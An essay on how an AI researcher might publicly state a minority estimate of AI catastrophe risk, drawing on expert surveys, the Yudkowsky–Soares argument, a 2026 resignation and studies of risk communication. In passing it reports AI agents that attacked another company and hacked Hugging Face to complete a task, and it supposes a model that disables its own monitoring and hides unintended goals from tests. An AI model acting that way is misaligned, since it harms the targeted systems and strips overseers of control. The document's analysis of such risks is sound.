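Some institutions reach a single decision without hiding the disagreement behind it. On the United States Supreme Court, judges who lose the vote can publish dissenting opinions under their own names. The majority's decision still binds everyone, but later courts can read the arguments against it. Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only dissenter in 1896 when the Court upheld racial segregation on trains in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, and the Court rejected segregation in schools in 1954. By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union publishes one judgment without dissents, so readers can't tell whether the judges were unanimous or narrowly divided.

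American judges can write a concurring opinion, which accepts the majority's result for different reasons. Surveys of AI researchers usually miss such differences in reasoning. One researcher may put the chance of catastrophe at 10% because he thinks dangerous systems are a century away, and another because she thinks they are close but controllable. Faster progress should alarm the first much more than the second. Court opinions, however, don't record degrees of confidence, and a judge who is barely persuaded casts the same vote as one who is certain.

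The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes disagreements among experts. The January 2025 edition said that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. The 2026 edition, according to International Business Times, said that current systems can't take control of humanity. Ruth could accept that and keep her 60%, since she is worried about later systems.

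A good statement of a minority position needs to include both how many experts hold it and why. Describing the range of opinion in words keeps minority views in the record, but a minister can't tell from the description how many experts hold each view, and three positions listed in one sentence can look equally common. The AI Impacts survey has the opposite weakness, because it counts how many people gave each answer but mostly leaves out their reasons.

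### What Ruth could say

Ruth should also say what she assumes about how people will respond to the danger. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that a single probability of doom doesn't distinguish someone who thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe from someone who thinks it could but won't. Listeners who mistake the second view for the first may give up.

She should also check that her estimate is consistent with how she says she would revise it. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that researchers will learn to find hidden goals in AI systems reliably, and says this would lower her independent impression from 60% to 25%. Their failure would then have to raise it to 75%, because her present estimate should equal the probability-weighted average of the two later ones (0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 75 = 60). If she would lower her estimate after success but keep it at 60% after failure, her present estimate is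 too high.

With those points settled, and both numbers in the opening sentence in case the journalist prints nothing else, she might say:

> "From my own reading of the evidence, I put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 60%. A typical colleague would say 10%. Allowing for the possibility that they're right and I'm wrong, I say about 30%. By catastrophe I mean that everyone dies, or that people permanently lose control of their future, at any point in the future. These figures are judgements, and they assume that companies keep racing each other as they do now, which governments could change. In a survey of my field at the end of 2024, about a quarter of the researchers who answered said 1% or less, and about a quarter said 25% or more. Nine in ten of those invited didn't answer, so I wouldn't rely heavily on those figures. I'm higher than most because I expect training to give very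 capable systems goals that nobody intended, and I doubt that our tests would catch them in time. Some colleagues think such systems are much further off, and others think we'll find and fix the faults as we go. My estimate would change if one team hid goals in advanced models and other teams looked for them. If the other teams reliably found them in several generations of models, my own figure would drop from 60% to about 25%. If they kept missing them, it would rise to about 75%."

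## When is a warning with full conviction defensible?

Ruth's statement takes almost two minutes to read aloud, and she may well find it too calm. People who think their building is on fire shout without first reporting how many other tenants smell smoke. Whether Ruth can defend warning people that way depends on exactly what she is convinced of.

### Three kinds of conviction

An expert who warns with full conviction could believe that catastrophe is nearly certain, that its probability is high, or that the risk is unacceptable even though nobody knows its size. Any of these beliefs might lead her to say "AI could kill us all", but each needs different evidence, and her colleagues' disagreement weakens the case for some much more than for others.

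To be nearly certain, a researcher has to rule out every way in which things might turn out well. Dangerous systems may prove much harder to build than she expects, someone may learn to control them, or governments may stop the work. She also has to rule out a mistake in her own reasoning. Suppose the arguments alone lead her to 99%, but she would go by her colleagues' 10% if she knew that her reasoning was faulty. If *q* is the chance that it is, her overall probability is

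0.99(1 − *q*) + 0.10*q*.

This stays above 95% only if *q* is below 4.5%. Hardly anyone should be that sure of an argument most of their profession hasn't accepted.

Ruth's 60% is a claim that the probability is high, and it leaves more room for doubt. With 0.60 in place of 0.99, she can say "more likely than not" as long as *q* is below 20%. But her all-things-considered view of 30% implies she puts *q* at 60%, so she can say it only as a report of her own reading of the arguments.

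To call the risk unacceptable, she needs evidence that the probability is above some minimum and a moral judgement about how much danger companies may impose on people who haven't agreed to it. If she sets the limit at 5%, her colleagues' estimate of 10% already exceeds it. Even if they all agreed with Daniel's 1%, she would have to be more than 93% sure that her reasoning was faulty before her own estimate fell below the limit. A 5% limit is also lenient, since even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes.

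So the judgement that the risk is unacceptable is the one least weakened by disagreement about probabilities, but it is more vulnerable to disagreement about values. A colleague who agrees with Ruth that the risk is at least 10% might accept it because he expects AI to cure diseases that would otherwise kill his children. Her fifteen years in machine learning don't make her a better judge of that trade-off than he is, or than a nurse or a bus driver. She can be fully convinced of her answer, but she shouldn't present it as a technical finding.

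News reports seem to contradict one another when these convictions are not separated. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described leading AI researchers as routinely calculating the risk of extinction. The same month, Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* called the view that AI will lead to extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts. Both descriptions can be right, because many researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously but few expect it.

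### The case for near-certainty

The best-known warning of near-certain catastrophe is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They claim that everyone will die if someone uses anything like present methods to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task. They don't claim that someone will build it. A reader who accepted their whole argument but thought there was a 70% chance that governments would prevent the attempt would put the probability of catastrophe at about 30%.

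Developers make an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its output is good, without understanding how those numbers produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that developers grow these systems rather than design them. They argue that this process will leave a superintelligence with drives that nobody chose, much as evolution left people with a liking for sweetness that artificial sweeteners can satisfy. In their view, such a superintelligence would have little reason to keep people alive, and people would be unable to stop it. Engineers could not learn from the failure, they argue, because nobody would survive to try again.

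Each of the four steps is plausible, but that doesn't make the conclusion nearly certain. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, given the ones before, the conclusion has a 66% chance. For the conclusion to reach 95%, each step would need to be almost 99% certain. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that survival, not catastrophe, requires many things to go right, as the worried group argued in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

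In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page accompanying their book, Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to assess both sides' arguments for themselves and to treat any explanation of the disagreement as an afterthought. Their own explanation is that the field is immature. They think practically every Manhattan Project scientist would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked a global catastrophe. The three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, however, are split. Hinton and Bengio are alarmed, while LeCun is dismissive.

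Yudkowsky and Soares say a field's immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who still disagree about the nature of matter can't build an atomic bomb. But AI developers can make their systems more powerful without understanding them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists who somehow grow larger and larger bombs while arguing about how the bombs work.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a divided profession means there is nothing to worry about, but it is a poor defence of near-certainty. If AI is still at the stage of alchemy, the alarmed researchers are alchemists too. An immature field would probably be divided whether the danger was large or small, so the division favours neither side, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it doesn't establish their thesis. They also cite a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by more than 300 AI scientists. But the signatories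 agreed only that reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and someone who put the probability at 2% could agree to that. The signatures therefore support the view that the risk is unacceptable much better than they support the claim in the book's title.

The advice to judge the arguments directly is harder to assess. Somebody has to do it, or the experts would have only one another's opinions to go on, and a reader who follows the advice forms an independent impression. But that impression doesn't take into account that some well-informed people have rejected the same arguments, which is also evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think the quality of the arguments is mostly evident from the arguments themselves. Yet the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed their minds after weeks of study. Perhaps they failed to grasp the arguments,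 but a reader who finished the book in a weekend needs some reason to think so other than their disagreement.

### Yudkowsky's record

Readers who can't judge the arguments may rely on Yudkowsky's reputation instead. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, warned against this in a 2022 EA Forum post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He pointed out that around 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought his own small team could build an AI surpassing humans, probably by about 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a single project to make a sudden leap with little computing power. The leading systems have since come from large companies that spend enormous sums on computing.

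Defenders could reply that these failures were selected, and that Yudkowsky took AI seriously long before most current AI forecasters. He was only about 20 when he made the first two predictions, as Garfinkel acknowledged, and has since disowned what he wrote in those years, so they are weak evidence about his judgement today. The 2008 forecast is harder to set aside because it concerns how AI develops, although someone can be wrong about how much computing AI needs and still be right about whether anyone can control it.

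Garfinkel argued against deferring to Yudkowsky, and his case for that is strong. A mixed record is a reason to give someone's estimate less weight, but it doesn't show that their arguments are bad or that the true probability is low. Someone who gives a 99% chance of catastrophe is also asking for more trust than someone who gives 20%, and so needs a better record.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

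On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Two days later, the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, *Fortune*).

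"Could" is compatible with any probability above zero. Coxon was more definite with the BBC. According to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, Coxon told the broadcaster that there is a high probability of everyone dying in the near future unless progress slows. This warning is conditional, like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but it falls short of the near-certainty they claim.

In a reply beginning "Jacob is correct here", Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, although he considers the risk from existing models low. His deadline is later than Coxon's. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, 10% by September 2036 would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance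 AI could kill us all?* wrongly summarised the estimate as more than 10% "this decade".

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he attributed his view to recent progress and added that most people could die. He gave no probability, and people might reasonably call anything from 2% to 50% "meaningful". His statement is closest to a judgement that the risk is too large to ignore, and his colleagues' doubts can't easily undermine that judgement.

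When the BBC spoke to other people who had worked at AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, some answered with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there found his fear exaggerated because he gave no details or evidence for it. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

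Because Fraser says "inevitably", his objection applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, but not to someone who puts the chance at 10%. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years before founding an AI safety company, explained the laughter differently. He said that people had discussed the idea for many years, and that employees hadn't suddenly decided the week before that AI would kill everyone. The laughter may show only that the warning was old news inside the industry, not that insiders thought it was false.

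### What anyone could check

Coxon's claims about his colleagues are easier to test than his claims about extinction. He said that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone, but the BBC's sceptics show that not all of them do, and by his own account many don't. He also wrote, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, that OpenAI "has not internalised the civilisational stakes". That is hard to reconcile with its staff earnestly believing that they might kill everyone. At most, his claim can mean that many people at these companies believe this, perhaps especially at Anthropic.

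According to TechSpot, he was at OpenAI from July 2023 until he joined Anthropic in July 2026. He therefore had three years of conversations at OpenAI to draw on, but only about two months at Anthropic.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, made a more precise claim, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026): "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If that is true, senior staff may be more worried because they know more. But the L.A. Times reports that this debate was one reason people left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The company's earliest employees, many of whom would now be senior, may therefore have been worried before they saw any of its research.

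Coxon's claim that senior people fear more in private than they admit to the press attracted the most attention. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that nobody can independently verify it. Nobody can check the conversations he remembers, but an outside organisation could test the general pattern by asking staff anonymously for their probability of extinction by 2030 and for the answer they would give a journalist. If the private answers were much higher on average, that would support his claim without anyone having to reveal a private conversation. The survey would be convincing only if most of the staff answered, not just those eager to reply.

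Colleagues backed Coxon quickly, but that is only weak support for his warning. Zeteo listed nine researchers, including Coxon, who had issued warnings within 72 hours, and asked what had taken them so long. But some of them may have been saying the same for years without anyone listening. Anthropic told the BBC that it had always been open about AI bringing unprecedented risks. If so, Coxon may have noticed a difference in tone more than any hidden information.

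The deadlines for some of his forecasts will soon pass. When asked about a swarm of AI agents taking control of the internet, he told the BBC that it could happen within six months to a year. If September 2027 passes without such a takeover, he will still be able to say that it could have happened. If he had given it a 30% chance, people could at least count the result for or against him, along with his other forecasts.

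### Interviews with laboratory staff

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has filmed interviews with people who have worked at the leading laboratories, including one in which Geoffrey Irving gives an estimate of about one half. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Irving specified no time horizon. His figure therefore can't be compared directly with Hubinger's ten-year estimate, or with the 70% that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives for the next three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

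Interviews like these can show that some experienced insiders are very worried and willing to say so publicly. They also let people explain their reasons, which surveys rarely do. But they can't show how common such views are. Palisade works on the dangers of AI, and a researcher who considers those dangers silly has little reason to give it an interview. If 10,000 people work at the leading laboratories and only 2% of them share Irving's view, those 200 people would be enough for a new interview every week for almost four years. Viewers who watched every one could wrongly conclude that the whole industry shares his view.

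The BBC's sceptics have the same limitation, since any large company has enough employees to fill an article on either side. If a journalist asks Ruth what insiders think, she can cite Irving as an example, but she shouldn't call him typical.

### The sceptics' arguments

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for his work on black holes, offers one of the more detailed recent cases for doubt. He questions recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs an even better one. He grants that some systems already improve parts of how they learn. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own software, tests the changes, and can become better at making further changes. But people set its goals and tests, and nobody has shown that such a process can sustain itself and accelerate general intelligence without people.

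He compares the problem to making life in a laboratory. After seventy years, chemists can produce many of the components of a living cell, but they can't get the components to sustain one another. He also doubts that optimisation can produce the great changes of framework in science. He asks what "loss function" (the measure of error that training reduces) would have led to calculus or the theory of evolution. He thinks it is up to those who predict an intelligence explosion to explain how an AI could make such changes.

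The comparison with chemistry is weaker than it looks, because AI developers can improve working systems a little at a time, while chemists trying to build a cell from nonliving ingredients have no working cell to start from. An AI might also become dangerous without discovering anything comparable to calculus. Maxwell reports a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that systems don't need to match humans at everything to be dangerous. Klainerman himself accepts that many of the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 are correct. He argues, fairly, that proving theorems isn't the same as inventing theories, but proving theorems is still much more than most people expected of these systems a few years ago.

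Klainerman's demand for an explanation is reasonable when someone claims that catastrophe is probable or nearly certain, but it has less force against someone who says the risk is unacceptable. Engineers have to show that a bridge is safe before the public drives over it, even if nobody has proved that it will collapse. Klainerman shows that nobody has demonstrated runaway self-improvement, but he gives no probability for it. If he put that probability at 10%, and the chance that it would end in catastrophe at 20%, the risk from that route alone would be 2%, twice Daniel's figure.

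LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a different argument in *Scientific American* in 2019, that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Evolution gave humans that wish because they lived in competitive groups, and engineers have no need to build it into a machine. Stuart Russell replied that instrumental convergence makes such a wish unnecessary, since even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. LeCun answered that engineers would build in safeguards and correct mistakes as they appeared.

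OpenAI's runaway agents provide some evidence for both Russell and LeCun. As far as anyone knows, nobody gave the agents a desire to attack another company. They did it to complete a task, as one would expect from Russell's argument. But people then noticed and moved to contain them, which fits LeCun's picture of engineers learning from faults. Russell and LeCun disagree about whether people will still be able to do this when the systems are much more capable, and one contained incident isn't enough to settle that.

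A more practical complaint is that people who warn of catastrophe can't explain how AI would kill everyone. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the arguments "sci-fi" and says they help the laboratories recruit, according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. Coxon has conceded that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. One answer is that an amateur who plays the world chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. But the amateur can be sure because the champion's record is public and the rules of chess are fixed, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Optimists also think an AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world, according to the L.A. Times. The missing details should lower a speaker's confidence, though not to zero, since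 defenders against new weapons seldom know exactly how an enemy will use them.

### The moral case for and against

Candour is the best reason for Ruth to speak forcefully. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will die or lose control for good, then saying "AI raises important questions" is true but misleading, because her listeners would never guess what she believes. Such hedging also makes different opinions sound alike, since a researcher at 1% and a researcher at 50% can both say that they have "some concerns".

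Urgency strengthens the case for speaking early, but it doesn't justify claiming a higher probability than one believes. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, told the L.A. Times that "we can't afford to wait" for more signs of increasing capabilities. Ruth can say "we should stop now" even if she puts the probability of catastrophe at 30%, just as people who smell smoke in a theatre leave without first deciding that a fire is more likely than not.

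The case against conviction is strongest when the speaker overclaims. Suppose the chance of extinction within ten years is 10%. If humanity survived the decade, as it would nine times out of ten, someone who had said "everyone will be dead by 2036" would be wrong. Hubinger's estimate would still be defensible, though many people would remember it as a failed prophecy. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, already treats the warnings of extinction as the latest in a series of inflated claims, alongside Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would disappear within two years. He calls the warnings "criti-hype", self-criticism that advertises a product's power.

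That charge fits some speakers better than others. A company can profit if people think its product is powerful, and some cynics told the L.A. Times that the largest firms want regulation to keep new competitors out. Coxon accused his own employer of acting irresponsibly, which makes a marketing motive less likely. But even a sincere speaker can exaggerate, and Jones is right that journalists should ask for evidence as well as a number.

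Warnings can also harm the people who hear them. *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) reports LeCun's claim that predictions of mass job losses are making high school students depressed. Predictions of extinction could presumably do the same. Klainerman says that confident forecasts of superhuman mathematics demoralise young mathematicians. Such distress doesn't justify hiding a real danger, but it is a reason to avoid claiming more certainty than the evidence supports, and to say what could be done. Forlini complained that Coxon's post didn't say what could be done. Coxon later told the BBC that he would welcome a slowdown, provided that the United States coordinated it with China, but people who saw only his post would have been frightened without hearing that proposal.

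Critics also worry that talk of extinction crowds out better-supported warnings. The science writer Ball (2026) makes this charge in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Klainerman would rather direct attention to people who use AI to concentrate power, manipulate others or escape responsibility. Qureshi and the journalist Jasmine Sun discussed the opposite worry, that popular anger about jobs, AI companions and data centres could distract from the biggest risks. The safety community is apparently split on whether it could.

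The two kinds of warning needn't conflict when the same remedy addresses both. According to Mesazhi, more than 100 people working in AI have signed a letter asking for outside evaluators who are independent of the companies. Such evaluators could look for both security flaws that criminals exploit today and signs that a system is escaping control. A permanent halt, however, would sacrifice benefits that matter a great deal to someone who worries mainly about present harms.

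She has the best reason to ignore her colleagues' doubts when she has seen evidence they haven't. Suppose she ran a test in which a new model disabled its own monitoring, and the company released the model without telling anyone. Her colleagues' 10% doesn't account for that test, because none of them knew of it when they gave their estimates. She could describe what happened with full conviction, and others could ask for the records and repeat the experiment. Coxon's post contained no such evidence about a particular system, so his readers had to decide how far to trust his judgement.

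## How do listeners respond to a warning from a minority?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that varies how many experts agree about AI extinction or how sure the speaker sounds. To test how Ruth's choice of words affects an audience, such an experiment could randomly divide a few thousand people into four groups. One group would hear her give only the field's 10%, another would hear her own 60% together with her colleagues' 10%, a third would hear an unqualified warning, and the last would hear nothing. Everyone would then say how likely they thought catastrophe was, how much they trusted Ruth and which policies they supported. The nearest existing evidence comes from one audience at Harvard, some experiments with headlines, opinion polls, and research on subjects such as climate change and unemployment figures.

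### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares present the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 people answered the same anonymous survey before and after. Respondents chose from seven bands for the probability of extinction or disempowerment if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded".

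The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The study's description of this as a rise from 50% to 70% makes the change sound larger than it was. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer each time, 29 went up and six went down, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be about four points rather than six.

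The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Field's warnings made no clear difference to AI researchers either, so Ruth may find the public easier to persuade than her colleagues. Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The study treats this as a sign that they had really updated their beliefs, but an hour with a persuasive author can raise people's confidence even if their answers become no more accurate.

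The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were asked about the same statement in a 2024 survey. A less interested audience might have changed its views much less, or might have walked out. The study also had no control group, and some people may have felt they should give a higher number after the talk. Because the evening combined a forceful warning with objections to it, nobody can tell which of the two persuaded people.

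### Headlines about extinction

Random assignment removes most of these problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used it in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in content.

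The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Both effects are statistically significant but small, at 6% or 7% of the scale's range. When participants in the third experiment answered on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

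The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that had called such talk "fearmongering" and asked people to discuss actual risks instead. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered people's rating of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, which just missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11, which is indistinguishable from no change. Ratings of the likelihood of present harms also rose slightly, if at all. After reading the extinction headlines, people still thought bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than extinction.

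Readers who worry about extinction don't seem to stop worrying about deepfakes. But a government ministry with ten AI specialists can't assign all of them to both problems, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Fear and policy

Much of the American public is already frightened. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports the results of an October 2025 YouGov poll. Three more polls appeared in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. They are a Public First poll for Politico, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026); an Ipsos poll for Reuters, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*; and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

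| Poll | View of the danger | View of policy |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | 53% think it likely that AI will destroy humanity | – |
| Public First, September 2026 | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 48% want a pause, 31% don't |
| Ipsos, September 2026 | 73% worry that companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm | 55% think a slowdown would be good, 13% bad |
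| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival | 86% support independent safety standards |

Coxon and his colleagues can't have created this fear, because more than half the public already had it a year earlier. They may have added to it, but the four polls asked different questions, so comparing them can't show by how much. Ipsos did ask one question in both August and September, and the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance in a sample of 1,277.

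Ruth's 60% estimate is a minority view among AI researchers, but it may not surprise many of her listeners. In the Public First poll, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Such people may be more surprised to hear that a typical colleague of hers says 10%, so accurately explaining that her view is in the minority could leave them calmer than before.

Fear of AI also doesn't reliably lead people to support a particular policy. In Public First's poll, 63% of respondents saw a moderate risk or worse but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw the risk without asking for one. On both the left and the right, 17% thought destruction almost certain, but 58% of the left wanted a pause compared with 44% of the right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises its poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Fear doesn't stop people using AI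 either. In the YouGov poll, 85% of those who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

Campaigners have begun to test which messages are more effective. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health raise more concern about AI than messages about extinction. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on dials. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the case for safety rules that worked with all of them began with present problems, then described the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, and only then raised catastrophe.

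Trippenbach and several colleagues work for organisations that campaign on AI, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect. Still, the two findings are consistent with each other and with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people were more concerned about near and familiar harms. They suggest that it would help Ruth to start with something that has already happened. They don't show whether she should mention that her colleagues disagree.

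### Telling people what experts think

Climate researchers have tested that more directly, because people often underestimate how many scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. They hope that people who learn the true figure, 97% or more, will believe that humans are changing the climate, worry about it and support action. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested this on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Co-author Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist, has worked on such messages for years.

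The effects here are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. The message raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw it above about 68% of those who didn't. It raised their own belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10. It raised worry by 0.05, which would put the average person above 52% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. It had no direct effect on support for public action. Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, found similar results for perceived agreement and belief. One of them, which also covered other kinds of message, found no effect on support for action either.

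Većkalov and colleagues found that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change had larger effects among right-leaning people and those who trusted climate scientists less. Critics had feared that the messages would backfire among conservatives, as one earlier study had found. Critics are right, however, that the messages mainly change what people think scientists believe.

This is hard to apply to AI because there is no 97% agreement to report. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* supports both "half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe" and "three quarters of AI researchers put the chance below 25%", which would probably give listeners quite different impressions. The climate experiment that comes closest to describing a divided field is *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, in which some people read that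 97% of climate scientists agreed and others read 63%. As its title indicates, people's beliefs shifted along with their view of the consensus. Even there, each scientist either accepted a claim or didn't, whereas most AI researchers give catastrophe a probability somewhere between 0% and 100%.

Another difference is that a climate scientist who cites the consensus strengthens her own warning, while Ruth weakens hers by citing the median. If the effects are about as small when the citation weakens the warning, Ruth could be candid and add "most of my colleagues say about 10%", which would correct her listeners' picture of the field and leave their own worry nearly unchanged. This is a guess based on a different subject, though, and a single online survey could test it.

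### One guest from each side

Ruth may not control how a programme presents her. Producers like to invite one expert from each side, and critics call this "false balance" when nearly all the experts are on one side. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether people can correct for it when they are shown exactly how many experts are on each side.

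In one experiment, 393 people saw how a panel of leading American economists had voted on statements about economic issues. On the panel, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars. The panel was divided on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing and 36% disagreeing. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side. On the carbon tax and another issue where most economists agreed, the comments made people perceive less agreement, even though the percentages were on the same screen, and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the minimum wage and another divided issue, the comments had very little effect.

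Inviting one guest from each side could distort a debate about AI, depending on the claim. AI researchers are split about evenly on whether the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%, much as the economists were on the minimum wage, so that format would be fair. Only a minority think catastrophe is more likely than not, so giving Ruth a single opponent on that claim would make her side look bigger than it is. If the producer pairs her with Daniel, viewers will hear estimates of 60% and 1% and may not learn that the typical answer is 10%.

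A disclaimer can reduce the influence of a minority view but may not remove it. Northwestern University's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement about the broad consensus reduced the weight people gave to climate change deniers. Koehler's participants had something better than a statement and still didn't fully correct for what they read. He cites earlier work in which telling readers that an expert held the minority view didn't entirely remove the effect. In another study he cites, people watched an interview with a prison guard chosen for his unusual cruelty and still drew conclusions about prison guards in general.

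Some of Ruth's listeners will likewise take her for a typical researcher, even if she carefully says that she isn't. That is a reason to give them the figures and not just the word "minority", though Koehler's results suggest that even the figures won't correct everyone's impression. His experiments used films and economics, and they measured what people thought experts believed, so they don't show whether anyone would become more afraid.

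### Trust in a speaker who admits doubt

Experts often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of this. In its first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

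The range made the number seem less certain, but it didn't significantly reduce trust in the number or in the people who had produced it. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.28. When the researchers repeated the unemployment test, the vague sentence again lowered trust in the number but not in the source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, later asked 10,519 people about COVID-19 figures. Giving a range may have slightly reduced trust in the figures, but it didn't reduce trust in their source.

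*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older studies in which 25% to 49% of people saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

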